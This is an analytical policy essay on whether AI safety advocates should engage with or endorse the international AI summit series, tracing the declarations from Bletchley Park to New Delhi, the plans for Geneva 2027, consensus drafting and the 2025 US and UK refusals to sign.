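# Should AI safety advocates invest in AI summits that may legitimize national AI races?

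## What are the AI summits, and what would investing in them mean?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers attend, along with a varying number of campaigners. A different country hosts each summit and chooses its theme, and most of the governments present sign a non-binding joint statement at the end. Four summits have taken place. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, as Swissinfo (2026) reported.

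AI safety advocates are the researchers, campaigners, think tanks and funders who press for protection against severe harm from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or a system that its developers can no longer control. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of them want governments to require developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and hold back any model they cannot make safe. Some want to halt frontier development altogether. Summits interest them because only governments can impose such requirements, and because American and Chinese officials attend few other meetings on AI together.

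The same governments also compete. A government is in a national AI race when its policy puts leading other states in AI ahead of caution, so that it sets aside safeguards that threaten its lead. Subsidies for chips or data centres do not amount to a race by themselves. The worry about summits is that respected safety groups may make racing governments look responsible by taking part or praising the result. Voters and legislators may then think someone is already handling the problem and press less hard for rules that would slow the race.

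### The series so far

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, puts attendance at 100 people for Bletchley Park, more than 1,000 for Paris and 600,000 for New Delhi. The figures are not directly comparable because Bletchley Park was a small, invitation-only meeting, while the New Delhi summit ran alongside a public trade exhibition with over 300 exhibitors. Measured by delegations, Paris and New Delhi were about the same size, with more than 100 countries at each.

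| Summit | Host and date | Attendance | Main text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom, 1–2 November 2023 | About 100 people | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea with the United Kingdom, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders or ministers from at least 27 countries, and the EU | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU |
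| AI Action Summit, Paris | France with India, 10–11 February 2025 | More than 1,000 people | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, including China, and a number of organisations |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India, 16–21 February 2026 | 600,000 recorded participants | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and international organisations, including the US and China |

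The British government under Rishi Sunak called the Bletchley Park meeting so that states could agree on the risks they shared from frontier AI and build policy on that basis. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a LessWrong post reproducing the declaration's text on its release, identified the dangers of frontier models as the main concern and noted a plan to meet again in 2024. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government also listed as results a report on the state of the science under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a British AI Safety Institute to test models. Bengio's report became the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out shortly before the New Delhi summit.

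In Seoul, the hosts widened the subject to "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted one text, and a larger group of ministers adopted another. China joined neither. Leading AI companies also made voluntary safety commitments.

The emphasis shifted further in Paris. Emmanuel Macron's government presented its meeting as an "action" summit about innovation and economic opportunity, and Macron announced nearly €110 billion of private investment pledges for AI in France there. He declared Europe "back in the race" and called on the EU to simplify its regulation. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement.

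India, the first host from the Global South, focused its summit on access to AI for poorer countries and on the idea, as Alanoca and Okolo describe it, that "middle powers" could form a third path of influence and reshape the global AI order. Alanoca and Okolo still saw continuity with Paris in "a clear move away from governance and safety toward innovation" and in the promotion of national AI champions. They mainly object to the exclusion of civil society, not to the neglect of catastrophic risk, and the wording of the New Delhi text supports their view that the summits have drifted away from safety.

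### What the New Delhi declaration contains

A summit declaration is a joint statement of what governments think or intend. It is non-binding, so a government that ignores it breaks no law and faces no penalty. A state that ratifies a treaty, by contrast, takes on legal duties. In his statement *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider recalls leading negotiations among 55 countries on one such treaty, the Vilnius Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

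Hosts draft declarations by consensus, looking for wording that no participant objects to. A government that still objects can decline to sign, as happened at the Paris summit, but hosts would generally rather soften a sentence than lose a major power's signature.

The short *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 states as endorsers, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The states include the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Iran and Israel. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February.

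The governments organized the declaration under seven pillars: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Under most pillars, they "take note of" or "recognize" some initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a shared library of tools for trustworthy systems. Neither verb commits a government to do anything. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. On security, the signatories recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". One of the working groups that prepared the summit was called "safe and trusted AI", but the matching heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI", and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text.

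Some work on testing took place outside the declaration. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that organisations and governments made separate commitments, including one to build datasets and benchmarks for evaluating AI in under-represented languages. That may well improve how AI serves people in India and elsewhere, but it has little to do with severe harm.

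On 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met, the Council of the EU circulated a revised *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) to national delegations in Brussels. This draft matches the final version almost word for word, with a blank for the number of countries, so anyone who hoped to change the text had almost nothing left to negotiate by the time the heads of government arrived.

### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

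In January 2026, Switzerland announced that it wanted to host the 2027 AI summit. The Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, stated then in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the existing budget would cover the costs, with a supplement from third parties. In August, the Council set the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle-physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its Delegate to coordinate the work. The department for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations.

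The Council estimates that the main event will cost around CHF 6 million. It has promised that money from sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political results.

How much room this leaves for frontier AI is unclear. The safety priority concerns the use of AI, and the August announcement contains nothing about frontier models or the companies that build them. But *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, describes the framework as open enough to include new developments, and there were ten months of AI progress between that notice and the summit.

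The minister in charge, Albert Rösti, has been frank about the host's interests. He told a forum in Bern in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) in Netzwoche, a Swiss IT trade publication. He said business and research would mainly supply the "innovation" half of the theme, while the state would contribute to "trust" through international cooperation.

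He gave that speech to a domestic audience from the digital economy. In July, he had taken a different tone in Geneva, before an audience of some forty countries that support online freedom. He asked governments to recognise the threats of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, and said that Switzerland would stress the participation of developing countries at its summit, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Neither speech, as reported, dealt with the harms that most concern safety advocates. A group that wants frontier AI on the Geneva agenda would have to persuade the hosts to add it.

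### What a group can invest

An advocacy group can put staff time, money and reputation into a summit. Its staff read drafts, meet officials and prepare events. Money pays for travel, rooms and research, which can be expensive. Alanoca and Okolo, for example, warn of visa and budget barriers in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. The effect on reputation is harder to plan for, because once a think tank's name appears in a host's publicity, readers may take it as a sign of approval, whatever its staff argued in private.

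The least public way to take part in a summit is to advise the host. In April 2026 the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace and the conference GenAI Zürich gathered views through an invitation-only roundtable and an open call, then submitted a report to the Swiss government. According to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*, two ambassadors working on the summit, Schneider and Markus Reubi, helped moderate the roundtable. Outsiders thus reached the responsible officials more than a year before the summit. Britain had run a similar but larger consultation before Bletchley Park, collecting views from hundreds of stakeholders.

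Groups can also propose text for the declaration or supply something for the host to launch. ICT4Peace (2026) asked contributors for practical tools and services that could appear in Geneva as "Swiss contributions", in addition to a political outcome. A safety group could offer a method for testing models without having to influence the declaration. Groups that do want to influence its wording have to start early, because if the Swiss follow the Indian timetable, the text will be nearly final by mid-June 2027, more than a week before the leaders meet.

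Side events take place around the official programme. Alanoca and Okolo observe that as the main agenda has narrowed, these events, including AI Safety Connect, have become more formal meeting places for people in AI ethics and safety. They give specialists a place to meet, but ministers may never attend. At New Delhi, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, criticised the exclusion of civil society on a panel in the last session of the last day.

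Switzerland has a programme of preliminary events called "Road to Geneva", open to civil society as well as governments and business. Some carry an official label. One was a conference on 10 November 2026 about how Switzerland can avoid dependence on American and Chinese AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), from C4DT, a digital-trust centre at the Swiss university EPFL, advertised it as an approved part of the programme.

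Private organisations can also endorse summit statements. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the Partnership on AI and the European consumer organisation BEUC, among others, signed the Paris statement. The New Delhi list contains only states and intergovernmental organisations, but a group can endorse such a text just as well by welcoming it in a press release.

Others refuse publicly by declining to sign, staying away or criticising the result. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, voiced similar concerns. Protest is a stronger form of refusal and can carry personal risk. After members of the Indian Youth Congress demonstrated inside the New Delhi venue, mostly over domestic politics and a trade deal, a court sent four of them to police custody.

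### Engagement and endorsement

Engagement means attending a summit, advising on it, proposing text or running side events. Endorsement means publicly approving its declaration, by signing, welcoming or praising it. A group can do either without the other, though people often call both "supporting the summits". Suppose a think tank spends three months proposing a paragraph on testing frontier models and the host drops it. If the think tank then publishes its paragraph and explains what the declaration lacks, it has engaged without endorsing. If it welcomes the declaration as a first step, it has done both, using the same amount of staff time. A group that took no part in the summit can endorse the declaration in an afternoon.

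Engagement gives advocates contact with officials, early sight of drafts and the chance to meet people from rival states. Endorsement is most open to the charge of legitimizing a race, because a government can quote it. Attendance is open to the same charge to a lesser degree, since a host can point to a full hall or an official side event as evidence that everyone was on board. How much a group's presence alone conveys depends on what the group says in public and whether anyone hears it.

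Resources that a group spends on Geneva are not available for the three main alternatives. Advocates can press national legislatures or the EU for laws that impose duties and penalties on AI developers. They can help a coalition of willing states agree on stronger terms without waiting for the rest. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November, is a recent attempt at cooperation outside the summit series. They can also fund research into verification, the methods for checking that each party is keeping an agreement, so that rivals who don't trust each other could still rely on agreed limits.

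## Why do summit declarations come out weak, and does refusing to sign help?

Summit declarations are usually weak because hosts draft them by consensus, so a single reluctant government can block a sentence. The host often prefers a mild text because it wants the summit to attract investors, and the agenda tends to grow with the number of delegations. All of this happened at the Paris summit in February 2025, and some safety advocates cheered when the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

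### How diplomats write a declaration

The host government writes a first draft of the declaration and sends it to the governments it has invited. Officials negotiate the text, often under a "sherpa", the diplomat who prepares a summit on a leader's behalf. Each delegation asks the host to soften or delete the passages it cannot accept, and diplomats put disputed wording in square brackets. This takes weeks, according to a Worldcrunch analysis of the Paris summit, and the leaders arrive with only a few bracketed passages left to settle.

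Before the New Delhi summit, the EU had less than four weeks to work on the declaration. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) dates the European Commission's notice that it would join the talks to 15 January, and the draft the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February was already nearly final. The Council restricted circulation of its drafts, so campaigners could see them only if an official passed them on.

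When a declaration requires consensus, the least willing government sets the limit on what it can say, however strongly the others feel. Suppose a draft contains a sentence requiring developers to test frontier models before release. One government wants a legal duty, another would accept voluntary testing, and a third does not want the subject in the text at all, so the sentence is removed. Inviting another government can lower the limit but never raise it. The limit also applies to each subject separately, so if one delegation objects to mentioning catastrophic risk, another the environment and another regulation, all three are left out.

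In practice, some countries' objections count for more than others'. A small state may give way rather than hold up a hundred others, while the United States and China have little reason to. Delegations can also accept a sentence they dislike in return for one they want, although a non-binding text gives them little of value to trade.

Meeting in a small group does not prevent weak declarations if the least willing government is a member. In May 2026, while the G7 group of rich democracies was negotiating a joint declaration on technology, French officials told reporters that the United States would not commit to tackling the industry's environmental impact and was unwilling to discuss regulating companies (Herrero 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*).

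### What hosts want and whom they invite

Sometimes the host itself is reluctant to put the negotiations first. The French government accepted weaker negotiations at its summit in return for a better showcase. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes that France decided to "go big" and invited more than 1,000 people. She observes that this made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract interest and investment in its AI sector.

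The showcase took up much of the programme. Organisers repeatedly promoted Mistral, a French AI company co-founded by a former French digital minister, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. OpenAI executives said that government leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting data centres built than in discussing safety, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres, so its executives are not neutral witnesses. But Macron expressed similar priorities in public when he advertised French nuclear electricity to AI companies with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug".

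India had similar aims. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser of the New Delhi summit, said one goal was to present India as a provider of AI services to the whole world, according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion "boost" alongside the declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* described the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

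A host in this position has reason to soften the text before anyone objects. Warnings of catastrophe sit badly beside an investment pitch.

Summits with more guests also cover more subjects. The Bletchley Park summit kept to frontier AI safety, while New Delhi had seven working groups. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told Transformer that he worried about dilution and that a good consultant would advise the hosts to push one thing, "maybe two". Singh rejected the criticism, saying that frontier model safety was still under discussion but that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley Park, and that "the worst has not come true" in the two years since.

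There are good reasons to invite more countries. Most governments have no frontier developers of their own, and officials in poorer countries understandably worry more about getting access to AI than about losing control of it. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, said that AI safety as a cause had done a poor job of including the Global South. But safeguards for frontier models are difficult to negotiate at such a large gathering. Lucia Velasco, a researcher at Oxford, asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss the national security side of AI with the countries least advanced in it.

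Before the summit, Singh's "safe and trusted AI" working group planned to produce a shared collection of evaluation tools and a "global governance framework for AI". The declaration welcomes the collection but contains nothing about the framework.

### What the Paris statement left out

Governments had already made promises about frontier AI that the Paris summit could have taken further. At Bletchley Park, they declared that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from systems that escape human control, and they agreed to build risk-based policies. In Seoul, ministers agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and to define the model capabilities that could pose such risks. They wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit.

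A risk threshold is a limit that governments or companies set in advance. They might agree, for example, that no company should release a model that gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon unless it has effective safeguards. Without thresholds, a government can declare that it takes severe risk seriously and never say which models are too dangerous. The work on thresholds was therefore the part of the Seoul agreement most likely to lead to rules.

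Transformer's *Leaked* published the full draft of the Paris statement, dated 30 January 2025, the week before the summit. The draft has no thresholds and no plan for developing them. In one paragraph on safety, the governments "commend" the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The word "risks" appears once, in a sentence about information integrity. Most of the text deals with access to AI, jobs, sustainability and market concentration. Its most concrete products are a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

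The final statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published with the list of signatories, is almost identical to the draft. The drafters filled in the number of countries, spelled out an abbreviation, and added a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, which appears in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Nothing else of substance changed in the twelve days between the draft and the end of the summit, although several experts had publicly criticized the text. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it a "wasted opportunity" with no action on AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called its silence on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

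American demands may partly explain why the Paris summit's statement was weak. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended the summit, recalls in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that *The Times* reported three American conditions on the first day. The statement was not to mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

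The published text meets only one of those conditions. It says nothing about existential risk, but it refers to the UN several times and calls for an international discussion on AI and the environment. If the Americans did set all three, the French refused two and accepted the one that mattered most to safety advocates. But Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", and delegates heard the same phrase from the stage. The omission of existential risk may therefore have had as much to do with the host's own views as with an American veto.

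The organisers also kept the safety work of the earlier summits off the main stage. They put discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room, while companies and researchers presented safety frameworks (the companies' published policies on dangerous model capabilities) in hotels around the city. According to CSIS, many companies had written the frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented one at the official event, where they launched products instead.

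### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit on its second day that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and criticised EU rules on online content and privacy. Without naming China, he told other governments that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would chain them to a master. The evening before, he had left the official dinner just before the Chinese vice premier spoke.

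The United States did not publish a detailed explanation for its refusal to sign. Most observers attributed it to the declaration's language on inclusion, diversity, the environment and multilateral cooperation. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had predicted from the leaked draft that signing would not suit the new administration.

Britain gave a different explanation. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The government also said it agreed with much of the text. It signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit the same day (HCAMag, *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*).

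Observers could not agree on what Britain had meant:

- Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, thought that the refusal could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley Park.
- Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, attributed it to alignment with the United States and a long-standing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.
- ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Summit* found the British position hard to explain and wondered about the "special relationship" with Washington.
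- Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data said it was unclear whether Britain objected to anything in particular or was simply trying to please Trump and US investors, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*.

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the list of Paris signatories, and hardly anyone discussed their absence.

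### Did refusing help?

Some safety advocates had wanted governments to refuse. The Future of Life Institute called on countries not to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the statement "actively worse than nothing" and said the UK was right not to sign it. He quoted Daniel Eth, an AI researcher, who had urged the United States to refuse if the leak was accurate and afterwards said he was proud of both governments. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that he was also glad neither government had signed.

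The argument for refusing is that a weak text can do harm. If governments sign a statement that leaves out severe risk, the omission looks normal, and the next host can use that text as a starting point. Max Tegmark called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards", as quoted in Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. A refusal at least shows that the earlier consensus has broken down. CSIS found that the two missing signatures dominated the news about the Paris statement.

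Others thought Britain had hurt itself by not signing. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, made that case in the title of *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, wanted bolder action against AI-generated misinformation. He and the Future of Life Institute both wanted governments to do more, but they disagreed about whether signing would help.

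Some people involved in the summit also valued parts of the statement. Nick Moës of The Future Society called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and noted that it matched recommendations from a consultation his organisation had run before the summit, though he still wanted stronger international work on systemic risks. Tasioulas and colleagues, ethics and law scholars at Oxford, welcomed the shift in focus from existential threats to human rights and the future of work. They would not have called the text weak for the reasons Miotti did.

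The refusals did not improve the Paris statement. Both governments withheld their signatures at the end of the summit, when the wording had barely changed for twelve days. A government that wants different wording has to threaten refusal while the draft is still open and say which changes would get it to sign. The Americans reportedly did make demands in advance, but their demand about existential risk was the opposite of what advocates wanted.

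The next declaration is a better test because both the United States and the United Kingdom signed it. The table compares the two texts on the subjects those governments had raised.

| Subject | Position in 2025 | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | US reportedly wanted no mention | No mention | No mention |
| Environmental impact | US reportedly wanted no mention | A discussion on AI and environment; an energy observatory | Energy efficiency and demand for natural resources only |
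| United Nations | US reportedly wanted no mention | Several references | No mention |
| Diversity, inclusion, gender equality | US reportedly objected | Included | No mention |
| Global governance | UK wanted practical clarity | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | General praise for cooperation |
| National security | UK wanted harder questions answered | Statement covers civil uses only | Security of AI systems, in general terms |
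| US and UK signatures | – | Neither | Both |

On the points that mattered to the United States, the New Delhi text is close to what Washington reportedly wanted in Paris. This does not prove that the American refusal to sign caused the change, since India had its own reasons to write about development and access, and the published texts do not show which delegation asked for what. Still, an Indian official who wanted an American signature could easily have learned from the Paris statement which words to avoid.

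Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 but signed the 2026 declaration, even though it got neither of the things it had asked for. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the 2026 declaration was too generic to protect the public, which is close to Britain's complaint about Paris. Britain's decision to sign in 2026 makes it hard to read the 2025 refusal as a principled defence of Bletchley Park.

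The refusals don't seem to have made the next summit much better for safety either. Transformer expected New Delhi to be a slight improvement on Paris, because the hosts had at least given safety a working group. But the New Delhi declaration dropped even the paragraph commending the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits.

Refusing to sign also risks ending the summit series. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits. An expert in international governance, cited anonymously by Transformer, argued that the forum is worth keeping even when it produces little. If something terrible happens in 2029 and governments want to meet quickly, he said, they will be grateful that the series exists. The Paris refusals did not end the series, and two more hosts have since come forward. But governments can also set up an emergency meeting without an annual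 summit, so the value of keeping the series depends on how much time it would save.

As a signal, the American refusal worked against advocates. The public heard a vice president reject caution, and anyone who praised the decision had to explain that they agreed with the refusal but not the reason for it. Mowshowitz conceded that the US delegation had demanded some of the omissions that made the text so bad. Connor Axiotes, another safety advocate he quoted, was unsure how pleased to be, because neither government seemed to have refused for the sake of safety.

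An advocacy group that itself refuses to sign can avoid some of this confusion by publishing its reasons the same day. But it has far less bargaining power. Hosts want the signatures of the United States and China, and few would rewrite a paragraph to win over a think tank. To get a better text by refusing, advocates would need a government that shares their aims, whose signature the host needs, and that makes its demands early. In Paris, no government met all three conditions.

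### Can governments repair the process?

Some researchers want to change how the summits work instead. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), published shortly before the Paris summit, makes the most detailed proposals. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University in Beijing, though not all of them agree with every recommendation.

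Their central idea is to split each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would bring together a core group to deal only with the governance of advanced AI. The authors list 15 countries that might qualify, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the EU. Leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover how AI can serve the public. Political declarations would concentrate on Track 1, so governments would no longer have to fit frontier safety, jobs, energy and languages into one text.

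The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika", so that no government could change the direction of the series on its own. Track 1 members would vote on bids to host and choose each host two years ahead, and the role would rotate between regions. A small permanent team would keep records and help new hosts. Between annual summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to check progress on earlier promises. Officials would then have had to explain why the proposals on thresholds were missing before the Paris summit opened.

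By December 2026, governments had adopted some of these ideas in part, and mostly informally.

| Element | What the Oxford-led group proposed | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Track 1 votes on bids, rotates regions and chooses two years ahead | Partly in place: governments named the 2027 and 2028 hosts in February 2026, with no sign of a vote |
| Secretariat | A small core team that serves successive hosts | Not adopted: Switzerland is running Geneva through its own Delegate and federal departments |
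| Participants | A core track on advanced AI and an open track | Not adopted within the series |
| Agenda | Three successive hosts and a Track 1 committee plan over several years | Partly in place: Switzerland consulted India and plans to work with the UAE, but chose its own theme |
| Frequency | A summit every year, with interim meetings | Partly in place: a summit is due in 2027, but there are no regular ministerial meetings in between |

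Switzerland's cooperation with India, which the Swiss Federal Council described in January 2026, could develop into something like the troika. But the gap between summits has grown from about six months, between Bletchley Park and Seoul, to sixteen months, between New Delhi and Geneva.

Geneva's two priorities, prosperity and trust, somewhat resemble the two tracks but are themes for one summit with one set of participants, so a government that dislikes the trust priority can still weaken it. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes that priority as covering the responsible development of AI as well as its use, which may give advocates an opening. Gianotti, the Swiss Delegate, will help define the summit's themes and encourage any initiatives that come out of it, so she would be a natural person to approach with a proposal for a separate meeting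 on frontier models.

Even full adoption would not solve the consensus problem. A separate track would keep frontier AI on the agenda and limit how many governments could dilute a text about it. But the United States and China would both belong to the core group, and either could still block a sentence. The hosts would also keep the final say over what their summit produces. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is political will, and that leaders have taken part partly because the loose format lets each host shape the event. Strict rules could drive some leaders away.

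Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had called for binding commitments after Bletchley Park, went further after Paris. In a RUSI commentary, he called it a mistake to try to steer the Indian summit back towards safety, because mixing extreme risk with inclusion and economic growth would produce a watered-down text on all of them. He wanted a dedicated process for the security risks of the most advanced models, which he expected to suit Washington better because it would not require broad regulation of the economy. Campos and Touzet, also writing for RUSI, preferred to try two tracks first and set up a new forum if that failed. They cited the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments shared knowledge about civilian nuclear power during the Cold War, as a precedent for drawing rivals into talks about safety.

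Two such meetings took place in November 2026, and neither overcame the problem. At the first, in Paris, Macron launched the text that the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global", a long way from Bouverot's "science fiction". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that signatories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained the text was too weak. The United States and China did not sign, so the narrower subject has not yet brought in Washington as Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped it would.

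Two weeks later, the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. The Finnish transport and communications ministry described the summit's main message as human-centred, well-governed AI with a fairer distribution of benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. The UN secretary-general also asked countries to establish safeguards within a year, as reported in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). But on the Finnish account, the summit still gave a prominent place to sharing the benefits of AI, much as the New Delhi summit had.

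## How could endorsing a weak declaration help national AI races?

Endorsing a weak declaration could help a national AI race by making the race look acceptable to people who would otherwise object. Critics of the summits call this legitimation, a term that covers four separate causal claims. Praise from a respected critic may make a government look responsible (certification). The declaration's wording may make competition between nations seem like the default (framing). A visible pledge may persuade voters and officials that they no longer need a law (crowding out). Access to officials may lead critics to ask for less (co-optation).

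Researchers have tested crowding out far more thoroughly than the other three, mostly in climate policy. Their experiments partly support the worry, but in some conditions a modest pledge raised support for stronger rules.

### What a critic's praise is worth

How much an endorsement helps a summit host depends on whether people trust the endorser, and many Americans do not trust AI companies to write their own rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a poll of 1,690 adults in June 2026, 43% thought that rules proposed by industry mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public. A company's endorsement of a declaration therefore does little for the host's reputation. An endorsement from a group that has spent years warning about AI can do more, because the group has no obvious reason to flatter the host.

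In a survey experiment about a hypothetical treaty to ban explosive weapons, praise from other countries raised people's support for joining, while shaming did not. But that praise came from foreign governments and favoured a strong measure, so the experiment shows only that advocates' endorsement could plausibly raise support for a weak declaration.

A group that praises a weak declaration cannot control who hears its reservations. The host can quote the praise in its publicity, while the criticism may never reach anyone outside the field. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) cites an analysis of the *New York Times* in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of commercial tech companies and 6% from civil society.

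A safety group's approval also helps only governments that want it. An administration that dismisses safety in public, as JD Vance did in Paris, gains little from it. The British, Indian and Swiss governments have presented their summits as responsible undertakings, so they have more use for it. The governments that advocates could most easily help are therefore mostly not leading the race. Advocates' approval could still affect the race indirectly if it makes a middle-sized country comfortable with looser rules at home.

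### Where the race language comes from

The Paris and New Delhi declarations contribute to national AI races mainly by leaving out severe risk while covering growth and access at length. Neither text calls for national dominance. The race language came from the speeches around them, such as Macron's claim that Europe was "back in the race".

One-sided optimism of this kind can affect what people want from government. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an online experiment in which a representative US sample of 2,142 people read about AI's environmental effects in either positive or negative terms. Those who read the positive version became more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise AI adoption. Of the experiments involving AI, this one is the closest to a summit declaration,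 although it concerned energy and the environment, not national leadership or catastrophic risk.

Race language also has strong sources outside the summits. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said of Washington, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents similar language in China, where, in the *People's Daily*, the Tsinghua University computer scientist Wen Gao called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. It also cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient rules may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over European and American competitors.

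Americans have partly accepted the idea that AI is a national race. According to Pew Research Center, 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important that the United States leads the world in developing AI, while 22% consider it not too important or not at all important. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to consider it extremely or very important (54% versus 34%). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that public opinion broadly matches the White House's description of a competitive race.

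People answer differently when pollsters make them choose between AI safety and other goals. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar preference in seven countries. In its conjoint experiment, respondents compared packages of rules whose features varied at random. On average, they favoured safety over innovation, government over private authority, and international over national regulation.

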